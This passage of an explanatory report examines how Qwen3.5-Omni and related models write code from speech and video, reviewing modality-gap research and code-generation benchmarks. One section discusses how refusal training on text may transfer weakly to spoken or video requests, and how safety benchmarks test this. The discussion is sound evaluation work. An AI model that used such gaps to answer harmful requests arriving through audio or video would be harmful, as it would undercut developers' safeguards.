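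How developers add the new input also matters. *Adapting Text LLMs to Speech via Multimodal Depth Up-Scaling* (2026) describes adding new layers to a text model and training it only to transcribe. The resulting model could also translate, simplify and summarise speech when given a typed instruction and a few examples. When the researchers instead retrained all the weights on the same kind of data, the model often just repeated itself. But *AzeroS* (2026) reports that training on transcripts alone isn't enough for speech to work as a general substitute for text. The two findings may be compatible, since the first rests on three sample tasks and the second on a broader test.

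Developers also deliberately use this kind of transfer for code. *VisCodex* (2025) adds the weight changes from a coding model to the language part of a vision-language model and leaves the vision encoder unchanged. This method makes sense only if the language part can apply a skill learned from text to the encoder's output.

### Combining skills learned separately

Transfer would let Qwen3.5-Omni treat a spoken request like a typed one. Audio-Visual Vibe Coding also requires the model to use speech, pictures and coding together, possibly without having practised the combination. Models are much less dependable at combining skills they haven't practised together than at transferring a single skill.

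In *Unveiling the Compositional Ability Gap in Vision-Language Reasoning Model*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled test with two small Qwen models that take in text and pictures. They used two skills: adding up the areas of several shapes, and finding the shape on a grid closest to a given one. Each puzzle came in two versions, a written description and a picture, and each skill had 4,000 training examples. The combined task, which the models never saw in training, was to find the nearest shape and add its area to the given shape's area.

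The table gives results for the larger model, which has 7 billion parameters. Models in the text column were trained on the separate skills with written puzzles, and those in the picture column with pictures.

| Training on the separate skills | Combined task in text | Combined task in pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 13.0% |
| Worked examples | 2.2% | 7.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 81.2% | 31.2% |
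| Reinforcement learning, with a description of the picture first and rewards for correct steps | Not applicable | 52.8% |

Training on worked examples made the models almost perfect at the separate skills in text but almost unable to combine them. Reinforcement learning made them much better at combining the skills in text. It helped less with pictures, unless the model also had to describe the picture in words before reasoning and earned rewards for correct intermediate steps. The description alone didn't improve the combined score, and the step rewards alone raised it to only 39.6%.

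Li and colleagues also found a case where a skill learned from text barely transferred to images. After training on written grid puzzles, the larger model solved 99.8% of new written puzzles but only 4.2% of the same puzzles shown as pictures. Reinforcement learning on text raised the picture score to 5.2%. This seems to contradict the good results from text-only training on OmniGAIA. The difference may be that Li and colleagues trained on one narrow kind of puzzle, which a model can learn as a fixed routine for a particular wording. Broader training on reasoning or tool use makes a model less likely to rely on such a routine. The picture puzzles also required the model to read a grid accurately, which practice with written coordinates doesn't teach.

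Newer work on text suggests that models often need some training in combining skills. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained models on single operations, such as inserting an item into a list, or on sequences of operations. Training on single operations gave little or no improvement on sequences that mixed insertions and deletions, but training on sequences improved performance on both single operations and sequences. One reason is that an early mistake spoils every later step. Another is that a model trained on single steps is never trained on the results of its own earlier steps.

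In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning helped a model solve maths problems with three to five parts only if the model had first seen worked examples with two parts. The paper notes that this conflicts with a 2025 study in which reinforcement learning taught a model to combine skills without such examples. In *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model performed every skill perfectly on its own, but its median score on pairs of skills was 0%, and no pair reached 10%.

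All these models have at most 8 billion parameters, while Qwen3.5-Omni has hundreds of billions. But the difference in how skills are combined is probably more important. In these experiments, the output of one skill becomes the input of the next, so errors build up. In the kitchen timer example, the model mostly has to substitute one kind of input for another. Qwen3.5 could already write a page from a picture of a sketch and a typed description. If speech reaches the language model as something close to text, replacing the typed description with a spoken one is barely a new combination.

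This makes it plausible that Qwen3.5-Omni could do the task without targeted training. It also suggests that the model should struggle with long requests full of phrases like "this one" that each depend on a gesture, because these requests are more like the chained tasks that models often fail.

### The modality gap

Models usually do worse with spoken requests than with typed ones, which shows that their skills don't transfer perfectly. Researchers call this difference in performance the modality gap. The Qwen team found a "substantial gap" in its own model and used on-policy distillation to reduce it.

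The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* doesn't give the size of this gap before or after the extra training. On VoiceBench, a collection of spoken requests, Plus scored 93.1 to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 88.9, so any remaining gap on ordinary questions is probably small. The report doesn't include a similar score for spoken coding requests.

Other measurements show that the problem is common. *InSerter* (2025), which has co-authors from Alibaba, reports that models become markedly less capable when they receive speech instead of text. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) compares matched spoken and typed questions in four speech models, and all four did worse with speech on both tests.

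The results from Du and colleagues suggest that the training matters a lot. Nine existing speech models, all of similar size except GPT-4o Audio, scored between 31% and 96% on spoken school maths problems. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 38%, while Qwen3-8B scored 95% from a transcript. The comparison is imprecise because the speech models contain different language models, some of them weaker at maths. But it shows that a model can understand speech well enough to hold a conversation and still reason badly about what it hears.

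Researchers have proposed several causes, and more than one may be at work:

- **Length.** Speech usually takes many more tokens than text, so each token carries less meaning. Du and colleagues estimate that "How are you" takes at most five tokens as text but 60 to 200 as speech in some systems. Qwen3.5-Omni uses only about six audio tokens a second, so this should affect it less.
- **Imperfect alignment.** *Understanding the Modality Gap* (2025) finds that the gap shrinks steadily as the representations of speech and text become more similar. Improving the match between individual words and sounds could also raise accuracy, which suggests that the mismatch is a cause. The tests used synthetic English speech and single questions.
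- **Mishearing.** Sternberg and colleagues found that the text inside speech models sometimes contained errors, such as "line" for "lime".
- **Forgetting.** Training on speech can overwrite skills that the model learned from text.

Alignment alone can't fully explain the transfer. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* concludes that speech can look like text inside a model without leading to an answer in the same way. Two representations can be similar overall but differ in a detail that the later layers need.

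*Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) lists remedies that other teams have tried. Many teams train their models to give the same answers to speech as to text, as Qwen did. Others try to prevent forgetting, for example by mixing in old training data or using separate experts for speech and text.

### Do refusals transfer too?

Developers train models to refuse some harmful requests. If most of that training uses text, refusing spoken and video requests depends on transfer, just as coding from them does. The shared representations give some reason to expect this transfer, since the model should represent a harmful request in much the same way whether it arrives as text, speech or video. But refusals and coding may not transfer equally well.

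Du and colleagues' results show that some skills can survive speech training much better than others. After they trained the finished version of Qwen3-8B further on speech, it scored 87% on spoken maths problems, compared with 95% for the original model working from transcripts. On TruthfulEval, a test of truthful answers, the scores were 42% and 71%. A developer who had checked only the maths would have missed this larger loss, although truthfulness isn't the same as refusing harmful requests.

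*Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) measures the transfer of refusals more directly. It converts each of 972 requests into 24 forms, using text, pictures, sound, video and combinations of them, for a total of 23,328 test cases. Because the underlying requests are the same, testers can compare how a model responds to each form. The benchmark also scores consistency separately, which matters because an average can hide a serious weakness. A model that refused 99% of harmful requests in 23 forms but only 40% in the last would still average about 97%.

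The benchmark also accounts for whether the model understood the request. A model that can't make out a harmful request in a noisy video may give a harmless answer, but that is weak evidence that it would refuse a request it understood. A later version with a better encoder might understand the same request and comply, so a good safety result for an older model may not apply to a more capable successor.

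Safety tests for models that combine several kinds of input are still new. *MCBench* (2026) describes itself as the first comprehensive safety benchmark for models that take in pictures, audio and speech together, and notes that Omni-SafetyBench covers only explicitly harmful requests. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* names dozens of benchmarks, none of them a dedicated safety test for combined sound and video. On-policy distillation may have helped refusals transfer to speech, because a refusal of a typed request would become the target for the spoken version. The team doesn't say whether the training pairs included harmful requests.

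### What this means for testing

A developer that tests a model only with typed prompts can misjudge how it behaves when people speak to it or show it a video. Models usually do worse with speech, so for most skills typed tests are likely to make the model look better than it is. This is inconvenient for users but not especially dangerous, whereas the same error is more serious for refusals. If a model refuses 99% of harmful typed requests but 90% of spoken ones, it answers harmful requests ten times as often when people speak.

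Typed tests can also miss abilities altogether. A tester who only types prompts might never find out that a model can rebuild an app from a screen recording. Qwen3.5-Omni's new ability was writing web pages and games, but a developer would want to know before release if a model could do something harmful with the same kinds of input.

The most informative test is to give the model the same request in several forms and compare the answers. For the kitchen timer, a tester could type the description and attach a photo, then replace the typed description with a recording, then replace the recording and photo with a video. If the code got worse at one step, the tester would know which change of input caused it. Looking for similar representations inside the model can't replace this test, because they can still lead to different answers.

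Testing every request in every form is expensive, but a smaller sample can catch large problems. If a model fails on 3% of harmful requests in a given form, a tester who tries 100 of them has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). Covering all 24 forms in Omni-SafetyBench this way would take 2,400 test cases, about a tenth of the full set. Catching rarer failures would take more tests, and a developer could reasonably use the extra ones on speech with video, where models have the least documented training.

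## How well do models write code from speech and video when tested?

The Qwen team evaluated Qwen3.5-Omni on dozens of benchmarks, but none measures how well a model writes code from a spoken and filmed request. The closest published scores each cover one part of that task. Researchers outside Alibaba have tested a closer skill, turning video clips into code, but they typed the instructions and didn't test a Qwen Omni model.

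### The nearest scores for Qwen3.5-Omni

The table gives the most relevant results from the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*. In the first three tests, the comparison model is Qwen3.5-Plus-Instruct, which doesn't take in sound. In the last two, it is Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Test | What the model has to do | Flash | Plus | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Solve typed programming problems | 56.6 | 65.6 | 67.1 |
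| IFBench | Follow typed requests with unusual constraints | 38.4 | 52.6 | 51.1 |
| MME-VideoOCR | Read and interpret text that appears in a video | 70.5 | 77.0 | 74.2 |
| Qualcomm IVD | Answer spoken questions about what a camera is showing | 66.3 | 68.5 | 66.2 |
| OmniGAIA | Use tools and combine evidence from different kinds of input | 33.9 | 57.2 | 68.9 |

LiveCodeBench is the only one of these tests that requires the model to write a program. The Qwen team lists it under reasoning, next to two tests of competition maths. Its problems are like those in programming contests, where a program reads some data and has to print the right answer, so the score is weak evidence of whether the model can lay out a page or make a button work. Contest problems are also much harder than writing a kitchen timer, so a model that fails a third of them might still write the timer correctly almost every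 time.

Of the team's six question-answering tests for video with sound, Qualcomm IVD has the input closest to the coding task's because it is the only one with spoken questions. Plus beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on it by 2.3 points, which the team calls "a substantial margin". However, the model only has to give a short answer to each question. To write the timer page, it would have to correctly match all three gestures to their descriptions.

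Plus may miss unusual changes when they are dictated, since it followed only about half of such constraints in IFBench, where they were typed. In Wallstreetcn's trial, the model handled an ordinary request to double the size of a button. A request for a Snake game in which the snake shrinks as it eats would be more like those in IFBench.

On OmniGAIA, Flash trailed Plus by 23 points. The gap was much smaller on two typed tests of tool use, at 8 points on BFCL-V4 and 3 on TAU2Bench. The tests differ in difficulty, which may explain some of the difference. But Flash, the smaller model, may also have particular trouble when it has to understand sound and pictures and take several actions based on them. If so, it could be much worse than Plus at Audio-Visual Vibe Coding, even though the two are close on Qualcomm IVD.

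Multiplying Plus's scores on LiveCodeBench and Qualcomm IVD wouldn't give a useful estimate of how often it can write working code from speech and video. The product, about 45%, would be the success rate only for a task that combined a contest problem with an IVD question, and only if the errors were independent. Building a simple web page could be much easier than that, and copying an app in detail could be harder.

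### A test of turning video into code

*Code2Video-Compass* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 recent models on writing code that produces an animated video. The benchmark, published in October, has 2,104 tasks. The model gets only a typed instruction in 718 of them, an instruction and a picture in 693, and a video clip of 2 to 10 seconds in the other 693.

In a task with a clip, the model has to work out where the clip's content belongs in a longer video, rebuild that content in code rather than paste in the clip, and write the rest of the video around it. For example, the clip might show a bar chart growing, and the instruction might ask for a one-minute explainer in which that chart appears halfway through. The model writes ordinary web code, which a tool called Remotion renders as a video.

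Chen and colleagues ran each model on the same 1,054 tasks, including 347 with clips. Each model had one attempt per task and couldn't run its code to fix errors. Qwen3.5-Omni works similarly when the user doesn't report errors back to it, but it has no reasoning mode, whereas the tested models used their makers' default reasoning settings.

The benchmark uses 17 measures. The most basic is whether the code runs and produces a complete, playable video. Another is a checklist of up to 16 yes-or-no questions for each task, covering things like exact wording, layout, colour and the order of events. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash watches each finished video and answers the questions. A program that doesn't run scores zero on the checklist, so the average over all tasks is:

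average over all tasks = share of programs that run × average for the programs that run

Programs written by Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max ran in about 70% of the clip tasks, and the videos they produced met about 91% of the requirements, which gives a score of 0.703 × 0.906 = 0.637. The last column of the next table shows this product for nine of the models.

| Model | Programs that ran | Requirements met, all clip tasks | Requirements met when the program ran |
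|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.1% | 92.9% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.3% | 75.6% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.5% | 76.4% | 83% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 87.9% | 78.3% | 89% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 85.0% | 82.1% | 97% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 70.9% | 62.8% | 89% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.6% | 62.5% | 89% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 70.3% | 63.7% | 91% |
| MiniMax M3 | 68.6% | 48.1% | 70% |

The best models are good at this. Claude Opus 5.5 failed to produce a playable video in about 10 of the 347 clip tasks, although each video had to follow a long list of instructions. The three Qwen models failed in about 100 each, and the differences among them are far too small to matter with this number of tasks.

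The last column probably overstates the weaker models' performance somewhat. If a model's programs fail mostly on the hardest tasks, the average covers only the easier tasks that remain. Even so, the Qwen models seem to have lost more points from code that didn't run than from misinterpreting what to make.

### Why the programs failed

About one in six attempts failed across all 15 models and three kinds of task. Chen and colleagues sorted 2,756 of these failures by type. About 60% of Qwen3.8-Max's failures involved missing packages or functions, such as calls to a function the toolkit doesn't have. Missing packages or functions and code that wouldn't compile together accounted for 83% of GPT-6 Astra's failures. Three-quarters of Claude Opus 5.5's failures were errors that appeared only when the program ran.

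These types of error have little to do with watching a video, since a model can understand a clip perfectly and still call a function that doesn't exist. On average, programs were also about as likely to run when the task included a picture or clip (about 83% of tasks) as when it had only a typed instruction (about 82%).

Many of the failures would also be easy to find and fix. If Qwen3.8-Max had repaired every missing package and function, and its programs had then run, its success rate over all the tasks would have risen from about 74% to about 90%. That is an upper limit, because a repaired program may hit another error. A simple page in plain HTML needs fewer packages than a Remotion project, so the kind of web page that Alibaba demonstrated would probably fail less often than these programs did.

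Qwen3.8-Max is an exception to the overall pattern. Its programs ran in 87.5% of the tasks with only typed instructions, but in 64.0% of those with a picture and 70.3% of those with a clip. No other model's rate dropped nearly as much. The videos it did produce met the requirements almost equally well in all three settings, so the visual input seems to have hurt its code much more than its understanding of the task.

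It isn't clear why Qwen3.8-Max failed more often with pictures and clips than with typed requests. It wrote about 30% fewer tokens, including its reasoning, when it had a picture or clip, and might have been less careful. But Qwen3.8-27B cut its output by more than 40%, and its programs ran about as often as they did with typed requests. A developer who had tested Qwen3.8-Max only with typed requests would have expected a little over a third as many failures as it had with pictures and clips.

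Claude Sonnet 5.5 reproduced the clips almost as well as Claude Opus 5.5, but met only 76% of the requirements in those tasks, down from 91% with typed instructions alone. Chen and colleagues describe this as a gap between rebuilding the clip and making the complete video. A model with the same weakness might copy the kitchen timer drawing accurately but neglect the speaker's instructions for the buttons.

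Scores also fell as the tasks became more complicated. When a video needed custom shapes or coordinated movement, most of the drop came between simple and moderate tasks. But when the code had to track something over time, such as a running total that changes in several scenes, models did fairly well if the connected events were close together and lost more if they were far apart. A timer that someone starts, pauses and restarts depends on this kind of tracking, and so does the length of the snake in Snake.

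### How much the models learned from the clips

The checklist can't show how much a model used the clip, because the typed instructions are detailed, averaging 594 tokens, and describe the clip as well as the rest of the video. A model could meet many of the requirements without using the clip. Claude Opus 5.5 met 91.5% of the requirements with only typed instructions and 92.9% with clips. The comparison is reasonable because most of the tasks in the two groups come from the same source videos, although the checklists aren't identical.

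Three other measures compare the result with the clip directly. To do this, software first has to find the part of the finished video that corresponds to the clip, which may run faster or slower than the original. It turns each frame into a list of numbers that represents its content, and then looks for the stretch of video whose frames best match those of the clip in the same order. This technique is called dynamic time warping, and it allows one frame of the clip to match several frames of the result. If the best match consists of *n* pairs of frames, the score for the sequence of events is:

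sequence alignment = (1/*n*) × Σ cos(*rᵢ*, *gᵢ*)

Here *rᵢ* and *gᵢ* are the lists of numbers for the clip's frame and the generated frame in pair *i*, and the cosine is 1 if the lists point in the same direction. Another measure compares the appearance of the matched frames. Software also tracks points through both videos and compares how far and in which direction they move.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the best results on all three measures, with 0.88 for sequence, 0.79 for appearance and 0.44 for movement. The three scales aren't comparable, and Chen and colleagues don't report what a careful human programmer would score, so the lower movement score doesn't establish that models are bad at copying movement. Among programs that ran, all 15 models score between about 0.41 and 0.47 for movement. This could mean that they all copy movement about equally well, or that the measure isn't sensitive enough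 to show the differences between them.

The judge is also a reason for some caution, because Gemini 3.8 Flash helped choose the source videos and write the instructions, and was one of the 15 models tested. It placed itself sixth on the checklist for clip tasks, so it didn't obviously favour its own work. On 200 videos that people also rated, its checklist scores correlated with theirs at 0.80. That is good enough to separate Claude Opus 5.5 from MiniMax M3, but not to rank models a point or two apart.

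### What the benchmarks leave out

Code2Video-Compass differs from Audio-Visual Vibe Coding in both input and output. Its instructions are always typed, so it doesn't test whether a model can follow speech or match the words "this one" to a gesture. Its output is a video, so it doesn't test interaction either. A model could draw a perfect start button but never write the code that starts the countdown, without losing points.

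Other benchmarks have similar gaps. The table lists the code-writing benchmarks that Chen and colleagues compare with their own.

| Benchmark | Items | What goes in | What the code produces | Inputs it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code2Video-Compass | 2,104 | Typed instructions, alone or with a picture or clip | A video, usually over a minute long | Speech |
| Animation2Code | 1,069 | A video only | A short web animation | Speech, text, still pictures |
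| SArena-Animation | 1,008 | Text or video | A short animation in the SVG format | Speech, still pictures |
| MMMC | 456 | Text | An educational video | Speech, pictures, video |
| HeyGen's Code2Video Benchmark | 168 | Text | A short product clip | Speech, pictures, video |

Animation2Code is a better test of watching than Code2Video-Compass in one respect, because the model gets no written description and has only the video to work from. But it is a limited guide to Alibaba's task, because the model only has to copy what it sees. The person with the kitchen timer sketch wants something that doesn't exist yet and explains most of it aloud.

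Someone could adapt Code2Video-Compass to speech fairly easily by recording its instructions. An average recording would be roughly 450 words, or three minutes, and Qwen3.5-Omni would receive it as about 1,100 audio tokens. The benchmark already has matching tasks with text, pictures and clips, so the recordings would show how much each model's performance drops when the instructions are spoken. Some instructions would need rewriting first, since people don't normally dictate exact figures or long lists of on-screen text.

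The Qwen results are only a rough guide to the Omni models. Qwen3.5-Omni would probably do worse on the same tasks than Qwen3.8-Max, Qwen3.8-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, which are newer and could reason before writing code. Its successor might do about as well as Qwen3.8-Flash if Alibaba built it from a similar model, but later training could also have improved its coding.

### Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash

Alibaba's own results suggest that the successor, Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, is much better at this kind of work. It gained 36.5 points over Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus on WildClawBench-MM and 22.3 points on AgenticVBench, and scored 69.6 on UniClawBench, according to 凤凰网. In the previous generation, "Flash" was the smaller of the two models the team evaluated, so this may compare a new small model with an old large one.

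A gain of 36.5 points is very large. If WildClawBench-MM is scored out of 100, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus scored at most 63.5. But 凤凰网 doesn't give either model's score, and a rise from 10 to 46.5 would mean something different from a rise from 60 to 96.5. The test also mixes coding with other audio-visual work and long tasks, so the new model could have gained most of its points by planning better or using tools more reliably, with little change in its ability to write code from a recording.

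The new model's reasoning mode and longer context would also help with long tasks, even if Alibaba hadn't changed the training data. TechNode lists coding as a separate area where Alibaba reported gains, which is some evidence that the coding itself improved.

凤凰网 also reports that the model beats Gemini 3.8 Flash on sound overall and comes close to it on sound and video together. These results don't show that it is equally good at turning video into code. In the clip tasks of Code2Video-Compass, Gemini 3.8 Flash produced a working video 92.5% of the time, while Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash did so 70.9% of the time.

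### Was the task now a training target?

Alibaba clearly wanted Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash to be good at coding and at working with sound and video, but it is less clear whether the company trained the model on the two together. *阿里发布 Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash 全模态模型* (TMTPost, 2026) describes programming as one of the model's general abilities, along with office work and operating software through its graphical interface. It then lists the audio-visual uses Alibaba added to these, including editing video, making music videos, producing and narrating films, and turning recordings into illustrated summaries. The list doesn't include writing a program from a spoken and filmed request.

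Alibaba Cloud's *Omni-modal overview* has a similar emphasis, recommending the model for analysing audio and video, summarising meetings and making subtitles. It also mentions the model's reasoning mode, tool use and web search. The launch coverage in 凤凰网, TMTPost and TechNode doesn't use the name Audio-Visual Vibe Coding or call any of the model's skills emergent. Alibaba seems to have stopped treating the coding skill as a headline feature within six months.

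None of these accounts describes the training data, so they can't settle the question.

Alibaba probably did some targeted training, because it was testing the model on a benchmark that combines coding with audio-visual work, and companies usually train for what they measure. That training could have consisted of long tasks with tools, without any examples of people describing an app to a camera.

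A good score for Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash therefore wouldn't help to show that the skill "wasn't specifically trained" in March, as The Decoder put it. The relevant evidence is the older model's training data and saved weights. Users could still learn from a score how often the feature works, which Alibaba hasn't reported for either model.

Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle to running such a test. 凤凰网 reports that Alibaba cut the price of an hour of audio-visual input by more than 93%, and TechNode gives the lowest input price as 0.8 yuan per million tokens. At that price, sending the model a hundred one-minute videos like the timer sketch would cost about 3 yuan, plus the charge for the code it writes. Most of the expense would come from filming the requests and checking whether each page did what the speaker asked.

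## Does the task need a model that takes in sound and video directly?

Simple requests probably don't need a model that takes in sound and video directly, because a coding model can often work from a transcript and a few still pictures. Direct input seems to help most when a request depends on the timing of speech and pointing. Even then, Qwen3.5-Omni did much better in testing when it wrote instructions for a separate coding model than when it wrote the code itself.

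### Three ways to build the timer

An omnimodal model could turn the kitchen timer video into a web page by taking in the whole recording and writing the page in one pass. A fixed pipeline could also do it, running the same steps on every video: a speech recogniser writes a transcript, other software picks out some frames, and a coding model writes the page from both.

The third way uses a coding agent, a language model that can run commands and use the results to choose what to do next. It starts with only the video file and a request. It might transcribe the speech, find that the speaker says "this one" at second 14, and extract the frames around that moment. If the speaker's pointing finger is blurred in those frames, the agent can extract more, which a fixed pipeline can't do.

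### A test with narrated screen recordings

*Omni2Web* (Han, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to Audio-Visual Vibe Coding than any benchmark in the previous section. Most of the team works at Alibaba. The benchmark has 918 screen recordings, in English or Chinese, in which someone asks aloud for changes to an existing web page while pointing with the cursor. A typical recording lasts about two minutes and contains 15 requests, some of which cancel earlier ones. Many requests are like "move this below that", which makes little sense without the video.

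Some models edited the page directly. Models also wrote out the requests as explicit instructions, which the researchers passed to DeepSeek-v4-pro, a coding model that received no sound or pictures. The score for an edited page is a weighted average:

score = 0.1 × targets found + 0.5 × edits completed + 0.2 × other content undamaged + 0.2 × revisions handled

| What interpreted the recording | What it received | What wrote the code | Score |
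|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | Video with sound | The same model | 29.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Video with sound | The same model | 51.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Pictures and a transcript | The same model | 47.4 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | Video with sound | DeepSeek-v4-pro | 51.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Video with sound | DeepSeek-v4-pro | 49.8 |
| Human annotators | Not applicable | DeepSeek-v4-pro | 89.7 |

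When Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus edited pages itself, it completed only about 12% of the requested edits. About half of its 29.6 points came from leaving other content undamaged, which is easy for a model that changes very little. When DeepSeek-v4-pro edited the pages from instructions written by Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, it completed about 42% of the edits, the highest share for any model's instructions. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus therefore understood many requests that it failed to turn into code.

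The 12% figure is the closest thing to a published success rate for the feature Alibaba advertised. It probably understates how well the model handles simpler requests, because making fifteen edits to a long page, some of them later cancelled, is much harder than creating a new page with three buttons.

Claude Opus 5 scored within four points of the best omnimodal model using transcripts instead of audio. This is a good result for the pipeline approach, but human annotators wrote the transcripts, so they contained none of the errors a speech recogniser would make.

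### What direct sound adds

Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also differ in how well they write code. To isolate the effect of the input, Han and colleagues gave the same model each recording in three forms.

| Input to Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | Editing directly | Accuracy of its written instructions | Result when DeepSeek-v4-pro used them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 23.6 | 28.7 | 31.1 |
| Silent video and transcript | 22.4 | 32.6 | 31.3 |
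| Video with sound | 29.6 | 49.1 | 51.1 |

Adding silent video to the transcript barely helped, but replacing the transcript with the original sound raised the last score by almost 20 points. This is probably because a plain transcript doesn't show when the speaker said "this", so the model can't tell which cursor position matters.

Two further tests support this explanation. Shifting the sound by five seconds, without changing its content, lowered the accuracy of Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus's instructions by 13.7 points. Adding timestamps to the transcripts and frames given to GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 raised accuracy by 8.8 and 15.0 points, respectively. A pipeline can therefore recover at least some of the lost timing if it records when each phrase and frame occurred.

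A pipeline can also record the pointing itself. *Just Like This* (El Alaoui, Bigham and Rekimoto, 2026) describes a system for editing 3D scenes in which a person might say "put a door on this gate, opening like this" while tracing an arc in the air. A sensor tracks the hands, and software combines the transcript with any gestures from 1.5 seconds before the speech to one second after it, so the language model doesn't have to process video. The 12 study participants considered 89% of their attempts finished when they could speak, point and demonstrate movements, compared with 47% when they could only speak.

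Hearing tone of voice is another possible advantage of taking in sound directly, but the evidence that models use tone well is weak. Billa compared speech models with pipelines on recognising emotions in dialogue from the sitcom *Friends*. The best pipeline scored 51.8%, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 51.9%, and the three open-weight speech models scored between 30% and 44%. On detecting sarcasm, Gemini scored 68.1% and the pipeline scored 60.0%. Newer models than these may make better use of tone.

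Results for noisy recordings conflict. In Billa's tests, background chatter generally hurt the direct models more than the pipelines. But *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-Omni-7B beat a pipeline with a similar language model at every noise level, and the gap was largest in the worst noise. The direct model may have an advantage when the speech recogniser is weak in the speaker's language, but one Korean comparison isn't enough to establish that.

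### How much the transcriber matters

Speech recognisers often mistranscribe spoken code. In *Lost in Transcription*, Havare, Mittal and colleagues (2026) give the example of "ASCII", a text-encoding standard, which a recogniser may write as "ask key". They found that a language model could correct many such errors if it had the context that the speaker was talking about code.

In *Talk2Agent*, Chiba, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how transcription affects an agent's work. They turned 351 desktop computer tasks into speech, with five human recordings of each, and gave them to an agent that used Gemini 3.5 Flash. The agent did hardly better when it heard the recordings directly (58.9%) than when it read transcripts from OpenAI's GPT-4o (58.5%). Its score dropped to 56.1% with transcripts from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, and was highest with typed instructions, at 61.8%.

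On 60 command-line tasks, which depend more on exact file names and paths, the choice of transcriber made a much larger difference. An agent using a different model, GPT-5.6-Luna, scored about the same with Gemini's transcripts (40.8%) as with the original text, but 24.2% with transcripts from the speech recogniser Parakeet. The researchers used synthetic voices for these tasks. A developer whose pipeline does badly on spoken requests should therefore try a better transcriber before switching to an omnimodal model.

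### Agents that choose their own tools

*Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether coding agents could handle sound and video without taking in either directly. A different team built Code2Video-Compass. The agents ran in Codex and Claude Code, the coding tools of OpenAI and Anthropic, and their models could read only text and images. Each agent got a question and the location of the media files in a sandbox, an isolated workspace where it could install software, write scripts and, by default, search the web.

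Besides OmniGAIA, the researchers used SocialOmni, which tests social perception; LVOmniBench, which covers long videos; and VideoZeroBench, which has difficult questions about details in videos. They used only the first 100 examples at each level of SocialOmni and LVOmniBench. The SocialOmni column shows results for its first level.

| System | OmniGAIA | SocialOmni | LVOmniBench | VideoZeroBench |
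|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, omnimodal | 66.1 | 90.0 | 69.0 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, omnimodal | 38.7 | 88.0 | 46.0 | 10.4 |
| GPT-5.4 agent, highest reasoning setting | 75.0 | 75.0 | 57.0 | 27.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 agent | 68.6 | 54.0 | 40.0 | Not reported |
| Qwen3.6-27B, frames and transcript | 38.2 | 61.0 | 51.0 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B agent, no extra training | 24.4 | 46.0 | 40.0 | 13.0 |
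| Qwen3.6-27B agent, after Code-X training | 43.3 | 64.0 | 60.0 | 18.4 |

The GPT-5.4 agent beat Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus on three of the four benchmarks. The omnimodal models led on SocialOmni, where small cues in timing and appearance matter more. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus scored 38.7 on OmniGAIA, far below the 57.2 that Alibaba reported. Chen and colleagues don't explain the gap, which may come from different tools or settings, but the GPT-5.4 agent scored well above both figures.

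These results provide little direct evidence about Audio-Visual Vibe Coding, because the tasks are mostly questions about media, and the agents write code only to answer them. In one task, the agent is given a photo of a campus tour sign and an audio guide, and must find the distance between the two places they mention. It has to identify the places, look them up and calculate the distance.

Success on OmniGAIA also seems to depend little on viewing images. When the researchers stopped a GPT-5.4 agent from viewing them, its score rose slightly, from 61.4 to 64.4. On LVOmniBench, the same change lowered the score from 58 to 41. Building a page from a sketch is presumably more like LVOmniBench, since the sketch contains most of the layout.

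Chen and colleagues recorded the agents' commands and found that the agents usually inspected the file, extracted frames and sound with the tool ffmpeg, and transcribed the speech with Whisper. They then searched the web or wrote scripts to analyse this material. Extraction, transcription and search were generally more common in successful attempts, while the agents' own Python scripts had mixed results.

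The researchers also classified the errors in 200 attempts (6,268 steps). For three of the four agents compared on OmniGAIA, the most common problem was trouble finding or using outside facts, at 35% to 43% of failures. That would matter less for the timer, because nearly everything the agent needs is in the recording. Misheard speech, missed frames and software that failed to install would still matter.

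### What Code-X training changed

The last three rows of the table compare a fixed pipeline with an agent that uses the same language model. Without extra training, the Qwen3.6-27B agent did worse than the pipeline on three of the four benchmarks. Letting a model choose its tools helps only if it chooses well, and a smaller model may waste steps or stop too early.

Code-X is Chen and colleagues' method for teaching such models to use the tools. They assembled 6,035 questions about video, audio and images, and used 4,042 to train models on examples of agents at work. They used the other 1,993 for reinforcement learning, in which a correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong answer in the proper format earned 0.2. An agent lost 0.3 points for answering a video or audio question without using a suitable media tool, and up to 0.5 for faulty or forbidden commands.

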